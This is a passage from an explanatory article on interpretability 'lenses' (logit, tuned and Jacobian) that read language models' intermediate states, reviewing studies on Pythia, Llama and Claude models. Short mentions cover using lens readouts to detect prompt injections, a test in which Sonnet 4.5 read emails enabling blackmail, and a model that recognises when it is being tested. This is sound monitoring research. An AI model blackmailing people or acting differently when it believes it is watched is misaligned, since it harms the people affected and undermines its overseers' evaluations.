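The last column of the table gives a reason to be cautious about single tokens. The lens with r = 384 has as many trained parameters as the full lens and a slightly lower KL divergence, yet the two disagree on the top token about a fifth of the time. Many of these disagreements probably occur in early layers, where the leading tokens have nearly equal probabilities. Pettyjohn and colleagues found that the first layers were the hardest to approximate, and that even the full lens was furthest from the final output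 there.

### Using one layer's translator on another

Belrose and colleagues applied the translator for each layer of Pythia 12B to the states of every other layer and measured the rise in loss, which they call the transfer penalty. The penalty was small for nearby layers and had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the similarity of the layers' covariance matrices. A translator works best on layers whose states vary in the same way as those it trained on, as one would expect if drift is gradual.

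The correlation can't show that changes in covariance cause the penalty, since both could result from the distance between the two layers. The penalty also depends on direction, and was higher when the translator came from a layer with the two very large dimensions and the states came from a layer without them. A translator that has learned to compensate for a large entry presumably overcorrects when that entry is absent.

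Translators trained on one model can also work on a fine-tuned version of it. Belrose and colleagues tested this on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 13B. They combined LLaMA's translators with Vicuna's unembedding and compared this lens with one trained on Vicuna. On general text, the lens built from LLaMA's translators was at most 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's final output than the lens trained on Vicuna. On assistant conversations, they found no significant difference. Fine-tuning seems to have left Vicuna's coordinates largely intact, although much heavier fine-tuning might not.

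### Does the lens depend on what the model depends on?

A trained map could predict the final output from features that the model ignores. For example, if a sentence's topic correlates with its next word in the training text, the map could use a trace of the topic even when the model predicts the word in some other way. Belrose and colleagues tested for this by changing the intermediate states.

They first searched for the direction in the state that most affects the lens's output. To erase a direction, they replaced the state's component along it with the average component over many texts, then measured the KL divergence between the lens's outputs before and after. Next they looked for the most influential direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. They then erased the same directions in the model's own states and ran the remaining blocks.

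At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model was 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens but a small effect on the model, so the lens wasn't relying on features that the model doesn't use. Some of the correlation may arise because erasing a direction along which states vary widely will disturb almost any function of the state. Every direction had at least a slight effect on the model, including those that hardly affected the lens. This is consistent with the residual stream holding information for later positions, which a lens for the next token doesn't need to decode.

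The next test asked whether the lens and the model respond in the same way. If a change to the state makes "dog" twice as likely under the lens, the model should also move towards "dog". Belrose and colleagues took the ten most influential directions at each layer of Pythia 160M and replaced the state's components along them with those from another text. For each token v, let x_v be the change in its log-probability under the lens and y_v the change in the model's final output. The alignment is

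```
(sum over v of  p_v (x_v - x̄)(y_v - ȳ)) / sqrt( (sum of p_v (x_v - x̄)²) (sum of p_v (y_v - ȳ)²) )
```

where x̄ and ȳ are averages weighted by p, the model's original prediction. It is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of changes, with likely tokens counting for more. The alignment grew towards the end of the model, and at every layer it was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. The modest improvement in alignment suggests that the large improvement in perplexity doesn't all reflect a closer match to how the model uses its states.

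### What researchers have found with it

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) uses the tuned lens throughout. Gupta and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B on Wikipedia passages and sorted the top token at each layer by how common it is. At the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, the top token was one of the ten most common more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third of the time in the final predictions. Almost 80% of those early predictions differed from the model's final prediction. Gupta and colleagues conclude that early layers predict common tokens and later layers refine those predictions.

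In early layers, the logit lens instead puts mostly rare tokens at the top, so the finding depends on the trained map. If a state contained no usable information about the next token, the trained lens could do no better than return the model's average prediction, which has a common word at the top, and it could do this with b_l alone. In that case, the common words would show only that an affine map can extract little from the state, not that the model has made a guess.

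Gupta and colleagues ran two checks on whether the lens itself supplies the common words. They first compared each token's average probability under the lens with its average in the final output, and the two matched closely. But training the lens pushes these together, so the averages would match even if the lens supplied the common words. They also trained a new lens with the loss weight on "the" reduced by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent top token in early layers. This is better evidence that the lens isn't supplying these words, because a lens that copied the averages in its training loss should have mostly stopped returning "the". However, common tokens tend to share directions in W_U, so training on the other common words could also have raised "the".

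The same study measured the average layer at which the model's final choice first ranks first:

| What the model goes on to predict | Pythia 6.9B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Determiners such as "the" | about layer 5 | about layer 5 |
| Nouns, verbs and adjectives | close to layer 20 | close to layer 20 |
| A fact that is one token long | layer 15 | layer 20 |
| The first token of a longer fact | about layer 25 | about layer 25 |

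Within a three-token answer such as "New York City", the first token appeared at about layer 27 in Pythia, the second at 20 and the third at 12. Gupta and colleagues take this to mean that models use less depth for easier predictions. The order is plausible, but the early layer numbers in the table are less reliable. A lens that returns "the" for most early states will seem to predict it early whenever the model's final choice is "the". Once "New York" is in the text, a map could also learn to return "City" from the current token alone.

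A test that doesn't depend on the lens also supports their result on multiple-choice questions. They took a state from Pythia 6.9B as it judged whether a review was positive or negative, and inserted it into a run on a question with options A to D. The model still answered with one of the four letters when they inserted the state in early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they inserted it in later ones. The switch came at about the depth where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options at the top.

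Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens to extend an experiment by Halawi and colleagues to models that the logit lens couldn't read. They gave BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models prompts containing worked examples with wrong answers. Accuracy under the tuned lens peaked at 40 to 45% of the depth and fell to chance by the final layer, so the intermediate states at the peak gave more accurate answers than the models' final outputs.

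"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" also tests whether the tuned lens can help detect prompt injections, in which someone slips an instruction into the input to override the original task. For nine tasks, the experiment recorded how Pythia 12B's tuned-lens readouts changed across the layers on normal prompts, then used two standard algorithms to flag unusual patterns. On five of the tasks, the better algorithm separated injected prompts from normal ones perfectly. With the logit lens, the same algorithm was perfect on only one of those five. A simpler method, which uses no lens and measures how unusual a middle-layer state is, was also perfect on all five and did better than the tuned lens on two of the others. The tuned lens therefore preserves more of the relevant signal than the logit lens, but it isn't needed to detect these attacks.

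*On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) used the tuned lens on five models, including Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B, to test whether wrong answers settle at later layers than right ones. The correlation between being wrong and settling later was positive in 97% of the comparisons but below 0.3 in 80% of them, so the layer at which an answer settles is a poor way to tell whether a particular answer is wrong.

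The lens is still used on current models. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) applies it to models from the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 4 and Llama 3 families as they process sequences generated by hidden Markov models. These are random processes whose true next-token probabilities are known, so each layer's readout can be compared with those probabilities instead of with the model's own prediction.

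### A frozen model with a trained reader

The logit lens applies the model's own unembedding "without retraining". The tuned lens also leaves the model unchanged, but it adds a map with millions of trained parameters at each layer. The map's contribution is clearest at h_0, the input to the first block, which contains only the current token's embedding and position information. A matrix A_0 can still learn to turn the embedding of "Barack" into a vector that W_U decodes as "Obama", as the unembedding must in a model with no blocks. The lens would then predict "Obama" because of what A_0 learned, before any of the model's blocks had run.

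The word "reading" is still reasonable if it means recovering information that the state contains. An affine map can't look at other positions, and it applies the same transformation to every text. At h_0 it can't tell the two uses of "bank" apart, so if the lens separates them at layer 10, the blocks must have added information from the context. A rise in accuracy from one layer to the next is therefore better evidence about the model than the accuracy at any one layer. Such a rise doesn't show whether the model has already formed the prediction that the lens returns, and critics object that the tuned lens can give the answer before the model has computed it.

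For some purposes the untrained readout is the better choice. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the hidden state to change what the model says. Billa built such vectors for five kinds of prompts in Gemma-2-2B, tried them at all 26 layers, and checked whether the layer where each lens is most accurate is also the best place to steer. The percentages give the steering effect at that layer as a share of the best effect at any layer:

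| Prompts | Best layer | Logit lens's layer | Effect | Tuned lens's layer | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies | 24 | 24 | 100% | 21 | 8% |
| Arithmetic | 23 | 23 | 100% | 25 | −2% |
| Sequences | 24 | 24 | 100% | 21 | 47% |
| Word changes | 23 | 24 | 99.7% | 22 | 88% |
| Geography | 22 | 25 | 0.1% | 22 | 100% |

The added vector reaches the output through the model's own final norm and W_U, not through a translator. Using a lens that corrects for drift to choose where to add the vector can therefore lead to a layer where the information is present but the vector would have little direct effect on the right token. The comparison is small, and the vectors for analogies and word changes came from only three and four examples of the target answer.

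In other cases the choice of lens matters little. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which studies whether open models can be used to explain closed ones, found no significant change in its results when tuned lenses replaced the logit lens on 100 yes-or-no questions. That check used a single training run and only some of the layers. Comparing two fixed labels is also an easy case for the logit lens, because any error that shifts both scores equally cancels out.

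## Does a readout show what the model is computing or only what it will say next?

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider before it can answer "8", although "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. A lens that returned "8" at every layer would match the model's output perfectly but reveal nothing about this intermediate step. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final distribution, which pushes it towards this kind of agreement.

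In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) proposed another readout, the Jacobian lens, which can find such unspoken steps. They work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Averaging derivatives over many texts

Write h_l(t) for the hidden state at position t after l blocks. A small change to h_l(t) changes the last hidden state at position t and also at later positions, because attention heads there read from position t. To first order, each of these changes is a Jacobian times the original change. The Jacobian lens averages these Jacobians into one D × D matrix per layer:

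```
J_l = average of  dh_L(t') / dh_l(t)     over texts, positions t, and positions t' >= t
```

It then applies this matrix before the usual readout:

```
softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l))
```

Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text resembling pretraining data. For Sonnet 4.5, they took the derivatives of the state just before the last block, because including that block sometimes made the readouts noisier. The method needs one backward pass per state entry per sequence, so a model of width 5,120 would need about 5 million passes for 1,000 sequences. But with only ten sequences, the method recovered intermediate steps better than the logit lens and the tuned lens.

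Setting J_l to any positive multiple of the identity matrix gives the logit lens, because the final norm removes an overall factor. At h_L, J_l is such a multiple, because the derivative at the same position is the identity and the derivatives at later positions are zero, with no blocks left to move information between positions. At earlier layers, J_l also contains the average effect of the remaining blocks. The difference between J_l and a multiple of the identity therefore shows the error the logit lens makes by skipping those blocks.

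For example, suppose W_U is the identity and the remaining blocks always add the first entry of the state to the second and set the first to zero. The state (1, 0) then becomes (0, 1). Applied to (1, 0), the logit lens gives the first token, while J_l maps (1, 0) to (0, 1) and so gives the second.

A Jacobian from a single text also reflects how the model uses a concept in that text. Suppose a "spider" component in the state raises the score of "spider" by 1 in every text. In one text out of 20, a question about legs, it also raises the score of "8" by 2. Averaged over all the texts, it adds 1 to "spider" and 0.1 to "8", so the lens returns "spider".

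Averaging can also hide content. If a component raises a token's score by 2 in half of the texts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, its average effect is zero, even though the model uses it every time. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) derives a formula for this loss. The lens weights a hidden variable by the size of its effect multiplied by two coherence factors, one for the distance between positions and one for the context. The paper tests the theory on transformers and on a Bayes filter, which computes the exact probabilities of the hidden variables.

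The Jacobian lens also omits any fixed vector that the later blocks add in every context, because a constant has a derivative of zero. The tuned lens can add this vector through its bias b_l. J_l h_l is therefore not an estimate of h_L, so there is no reason to expect the Jacobian lens to predict the next token well.

Because the lens averages over later positions, it returns words that the model may say at any point in the following text. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) describe its output as an expectation over future readouts in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*. They separate this expectation into short-horizon predictions and a sparse set of concepts, and report that this makes the intermediate concepts easier to read.

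Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind notes in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that versions of the lens restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens in Gurnee and colleagues' tests. Most of the measured advantage over the logit lens therefore comes from later positions. This makes sense for facts that a model retrieves before using them. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball", which is unlikely to be the next token but may well appear later.

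### Three lenses on the same states

Gurnee and colleagues number the layers of Sonnet 4.5 from 0 to 100, so that a layer's number is its depth in percent. The three lenses returned roughly the following:

| Layers | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33 | Noise | Predictions that owe little to the state | Noise |
| 38–58 | Mostly fragments | The eventual output | Some intermediate concepts |
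| 62–92 | Many intermediate concepts | The eventual output | Intermediate concepts |
| Last few | The next token | The next token | The next token |

One of their prompts has the answer "red", which the model reaches through the unspoken concept "Mars". The Jacobian lens returned "color", then "Mars", then "red" at increasing depth. The logit lens also returned "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens returned "red" from layer 38 onwards, with "Mars" lower in some of its lists.

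The vectors used for the readouts change with depth in the same way. Each token's lens vector is its row of W_U J_l, while the logit lens uses its row of W_U. In the first third of the model, these two vectors were almost perpendicular on average. Their cosine rose to about 0.7 over the next 20 layers or so and approached 1 at the end. The logit lens is therefore a good shortcut only in the later part of this model, where Gurnee and colleagues still recommend it.

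When a calculation has several steps, we can check whether the readouts follow the same order. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 has to compute 21, then 42, then 49. Under the Jacobian lens, 21 reached the top rank at around layer 71, followed by 42 about eight layers later and 49 only in the final layers. In patching experiments, these numbers affected the answer at the same depths.

The tuned lens skips these steps because it can use correlations that play no part in the model's computation. Suppose an entry x of the state and a fact z at an earlier position are each 1 or −1 equally often, and they agree in 80% of texts. A late head copies z into the final state, whatever x is. The derivative of the final state with respect to x is zero, so the Jacobian lens returns nothing for x. But the best linear prediction of z from x is 0.6x, so the tuned lens's trained map can partly predict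 z before the head copies it.

Without such confounding, the two approaches would give more similar results. If the states were normally distributed and the final state depended only on them, the average derivative would equal the matrix of the best linear prediction. This follows from Stein's lemma, which Gurnee and colleagues use to motivate a related lens. Real states aren't normally distributed, and the final state at a position also depends on other positions, so the two matrices can differ greatly.

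### Two standards for a good readout

Which lens is best depends on what the readout is for. Gurnee and colleagues measured how closely each lens matched Sonnet 4.5's next-token distribution. The tuned lens was best at every depth. The Jacobian lens was worst, with a higher KL divergence than even the logit lens through most of the network.

Judging a readout by its agreement with the model's output is practical because the output provides a correct answer at every position of any text, so researchers don't need to know in advance what the model computes. It is also the right standard for some questions, such as whether one could stop the computation early without changing the prediction. But a trained map can score well on this standard by predicting what later blocks will do.

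The other standard is whether a readout recovers the model's intermediate steps. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with six sets of prompts. Each prompt has an intermediate concept that is a single token and is neither in the input nor the predicted token. They counted a concept as recovered if it ranked among the top k tokens at any layer, and combined the results over a range of k. The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step facts and associations but large for translation, arithmetic, rhymes and spelling errors.

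The tuned lens came last overall and recovered almost nothing for associations and rhymes. In these two sets, the next token was a full stop or a line break, so even a perfect prediction of the output would not include the concept. This test favours the Jacobian lens by design, just as the first test favours the tuned lens.

The second standard also has gaps. Researchers must know the intermediate steps in advance, and a model may take a different route than they expect. The score counts only whether the expected word appears, so it doesn't penalize a lens for also showing irrelevant words. Even a correct word could be a by-product that no later block uses, and researchers can rule this out only by changing the state.

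### Early guesses and the bias

In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues found that almost all of this advantage came from the bias b_l. The matrix A_l was close to the identity in those layers, and when they removed the bias, the KL divergence between the two lenses' readouts fell to nearly zero. Since b_l is the same for every text, the advantage it gives doesn't come from information in the state.

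A bias can hide the difference between two states. Suppose the tokens are "Paris", "Rome" and "the", W_U is the identity, and the final normalization is RMSNorm without a learned scale. The logit lens gives "Paris" a probability of 0.72 for the state (0.1, −0.1, 0), and "Rome" the same probability for (−0.1, 0.1, 0). If we add a bias of (0, 0, 2) to each state before normalization, the readout gives "the" a probability of 0.74 in both cases, so the top token no longer distinguishes the two states.

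If the translators for Pythia behave like those for Sonnet 4.5, the common words that Gupta and colleagues found in early layers come mainly from b_l. One could test this by comparing each early readout with the best constant prediction, which ignores the text. Only the improvement over that prediction would reflect the state.

The result for Sonnet 4.5 may not hold for every tuned lens. Belrose and colleagues initialize each A_l to the identity, so short training could leave it there even if the state contains useful information. In Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2, Lombardo and colleagues' trained readouts of early layers matched the model's final choice more often than always guessing the same token probably would, so those states seem to contain usable information about the next token.

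The Jacobian lens also returns noise in the first third of Sonnet 4.5. Either these states hold little that the model could put into words, or an average derivative across the rest of the network is too crude to find it. Gurnee and colleagues looked for a change at this depth without using the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", followed by a country, they replaced the country's embedding with a mixture:

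```
(1 - a) e_B + a e_A        for a between 0 and 1
```

Here e_A and e_B are the embeddings of two country names. In early layers, the state at that position moved along the line between the states for the two pure inputs roughly in proportion to a. From about layer 38 onwards, it stayed close to one end and switched sharply to the other at a threshold. A continuous function can switch this sharply if its derivative is large enough. The sharp switch first appears at about the same depth as the meaningful readouts, so the boundary is probably a property of the model, although this doesn't prove that the earlier states hold nothing readable.

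### Swapping one concept for another

To test whether a model uses a concept, one can replace it in the middle of the computation and see whether the answer changes accordingly. For a source token s and a target token t, Gurnee and colleagues put the two lens vectors in the columns of a matrix V and compute

```
c         = V⁺ h
h_patched = h + V (swap(c) - c)
```

Multiplying h by V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, gives the coefficients of the combination of the two lens vectors that is closest to h. Swapping these coefficients exchanges the two concepts and leaves the part of h perpendicular to both lens vectors unchanged.

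For example, let v_s = (1, 0, 0), v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (2, 0, 5). The coefficients of h on v_s and v_t are 2 and 0, so swapping them changes h to (1.2, 1.6, 5). Before the swap, the dot product of h and v_t is 1.2, even though h contains none of the target concept, because the two lens vectors overlap. The pseudoinverse corrects for this overlap.

In the question about web-spinning animals, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with one unspoken step, such swaps made the corresponding new answer rank first in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps using logit lens or tuned lens vectors succeeded less often in all three models.

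Swapping the lens vector for "spider" might also change the answer directly, without involving the intermediate step, if that vector partly overlapped with the one for "8". Gurnee and colleagues therefore compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, as expected if the model first finds the animal and then its number of legs.

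They also tested whether the lens vectors matter more than other directions that represent the same concept. In the first of two tests, they told the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. To get a vector for each concept, they took the model's states from before its answer to "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They split this vector into a readable part, which is a sum of 16 lens vectors with non-negative weights, and a remainder. The readable part held a median of only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance.

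The second test used 90 questions with an unspoken step. This time the vector came from prompts that imply the same intermediate concept in different ways, and the readable part used 25 lens vectors.

| What they swapped | Target among the top five outputs (naming an item) | New answer ranked first (unspoken step) |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Readable part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
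| The rest | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the concept's lens coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The result for naming an item follows partly from the definition of the lens vectors, which are directions that make the model say particular words. The researchers also rescaled all the changes in this test to the same size, so it compares the effects of changes of equal length, not the natural contributions of the two parts. A part with 7% of the variance is naturally about a quarter as long as the whole vector.

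The test with an unspoken step is better evidence that the model computes with these directions, because the model never has to output the swapped concept. The rest of the vector still changed the answer in 28% of cases. Keeping the concept's lens coordinates at their original values throughout the run removed most of this effect. The rest of the vector therefore seems to affect the answer mainly by causing later blocks to write the concept back into the readable directions.

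### Readable but unused, used but unreadable

A concept can appear in the readout without affecting the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in a language that the text never names, such as Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the Jacobian lens about equally often whether the model had to name the language, answer a question that depends on it, continue the passage, or detect a sentence in another language.

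After researchers replaced the model's representation of "Spanish" with that of "French", the model named a Spanish passage's language as French. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed an inserted French sentence. The same pattern held across eight passages. The word "Spanish" in a readout therefore doesn't show that the model uses this representation to write Spanish.

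A model can also compute a quantity that the readout doesn't show. When Sonnet 4.5 continues text with lines of limited width, it breaks the lines at about the right column, so it must keep some record of how many characters the line contains. But no numbers appeared in the readout, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. A word's absence from the readout is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't computing the quantity it names.

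Even for tasks that depend on readable concepts, swaps often fail. Gurnee and colleagues tested the same swap on several questions about one thing, such as the capital, language and continent of France. If the model uses the same representation of France for each question, replacing "France" with "China" should change all the answers. The expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. They tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present along its lens vector, so the model may represent numbers in other directions or compute with them differently.

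Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active lens vectors at each position across a range of middle layers. They kept the vectors for words the model was about to say, so that any loss of accuracy wouldn't simply come from blocking the answer. Removing vectors across the widest range of layers reduced accuracy to nearly zero on questions that required an unstated intermediate step, but hardly affected the model's ability to classify sentiment or find an answer in a given passage. Accuracy on school maths problems fell less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because the intermediate results were then available as text.

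### How much of the state a lens can cover

Sonnet 4.5 has more lens vectors than dimensions, and together they may span the whole space of states. Allowing any combination of them would then make every state count as readable. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few vectors at a time, with non-negative weights. They stop adding vectors when the next one improves the reconstruction less than a random direction would. In the middle layers, the median stopping point is about 25 vectors.

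With that number of vectors, the reconstruction explained at most 10% of the variance of the states beyond what random directions explained. This figure depends on the rule for choosing the number of vectors. According to *J-Space* (2026), an independent explanation of the method, the figure is not a share of the model's dimensions or of its information. A few entries that vary greatly can account for most of the variance but have little effect on the output. Still, a list of words from the lens leaves out most of what varies in the state.

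The lens is also limited to single-token concepts. When Sonnet 4.5 read emails that would let it blackmail someone, the top readouts included only the fragment "black". To cover longer words, Gurnee and colleagues built "template" vectors for about 12,700 common words by averaging the model's states just before it would say each word. These vectors worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, while the Jacobian lens got much worse as words got longer. However, they are learned from correlations and, like the tuned lens, sometimes return the final answer too early.

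The tokens a lens can show depend partly on the tokeniser. Qwen 3.6 27B has single Chinese tokens for whole phrases such as "what does it mean". Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia found these tokens in Jacobian lens readouts at ambiguous sentences, crossword clues and lines of poetry. Subtracting the tokens' directions made the model less likely to recognise puns and rhymes, although removing the directions altogether had little effect. Nanda calls the results preliminary. A model whose vocabulary lacks such phrases could compute the same thing, but no single token would reveal it.

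Even a complete list of concepts would not show how they are related. A readout can contain "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing whether eight is the number of legs or the number of spiders.

### Results on other models

Nanda and his collaborators tested the main claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, using a lens computed from 25 sequences. They reproduced the translation and spelling results, and found that swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported. The tests on rhymes and arithmetic failed, which they think may be due to mistakes in their setup or a weaker model.

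Their test of questions with an unspoken step gave a less favourable result than Anthropic's. Swapping the intermediate step changed the answers, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. The model might have stored something like "Frenchness" and combined it with "capital" to get "Paris" without first identifying France. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy, with many closely related pairs such as France and Paris. He finds this explanation unlikely for Anthropic's models because the intermediate swaps took effect earlier in them.

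Results from smaller models are mixed. *J-Space* applied both lenses to Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer Google model, on the text "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. In one of three models in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), the Jacobian lens gave a probability of 0.54 to a sport the model was describing without naming, while the logit lens returned punctuation.

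*J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports that the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers on one of two measures. Fitting the lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 made little difference. The Jacobian lens ranked the correct answer 11,184th at the first of these layers and reached single digits only at the last. A poor rank for the final answer was expected, since Gurnee and colleagues also found the Jacobian lens worst at predicting the output. But the post reports that the lens also did worse on a task where the theory behind it predicts an advantage, so the method may not work on every small model.

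*MicroLens* (2026) presents a viewer for both lenses and finds that which one works better depends on the intervention. On two tasks that require looking up a fact, Jacobian-lens swaps produced the new answer for 73% and 45% of pairs, compared with 2% and 16% for logit-lens swaps at the same layers. Random changes of the same size succeeded at most 1% of the time. But when the aim was only to make the model say a given word, adding the logit-lens direction worked for at least 90% of items from layers 6 to 8 onwards, while the Jacobian-lens direction reached that level only at layers 22 to 30. A row of W_U added to the residual stream stays there until the end unless a block cancels it. The Jacobian lens uses a derivative, which describes the effect of small changes, and a large push goes beyond that range.

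The same study found that a Jacobian-lens swap worked for only one of 100 pairs in an antonym task. At the word "comfortable", for example, the lens returned formatting tokens, even though the state there contained the word. The worse the lens ranked a word at its own position, the less the swap resembled pasting in the state for the new word, with a rank correlation of −0.62. *MicroLens* therefore recommends checking that the lens shows a word at its own token before using that word's direction for a swap.

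*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of the language model Minerva-7B, also concludes that the Jacobian lens is more useful for reading states than for changing them. Its evidence is limited, since the study describes its own automatic causal test as unreliable. Nanda expects the same difference because an intervention adds the errors in a lens vector to the state, where later blocks can amplify them, whereas a person reading the lens's list of words can ignore a few irrelevant ones.

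A reader also has to decide which words in a list count. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results and ignored them in its reply, while the lens returned "fake", "injection" and "fraud". Nanda considers the lens a good way to generate hypotheses about a model's behaviour, but he expects many false positives and wouldn't rely on it to confirm them.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) measures how reliable such readings are by using the lens to predict whether a model will emit a marker connected with recognising a test. The score is the AUC, the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Anthropic's way of reading the lens reached a median AUC of 0.53 across four sets of prompts. A longer list of relevant words raised the median to 0.72, with results ranging from 0.52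 to 0.82 across the sets.
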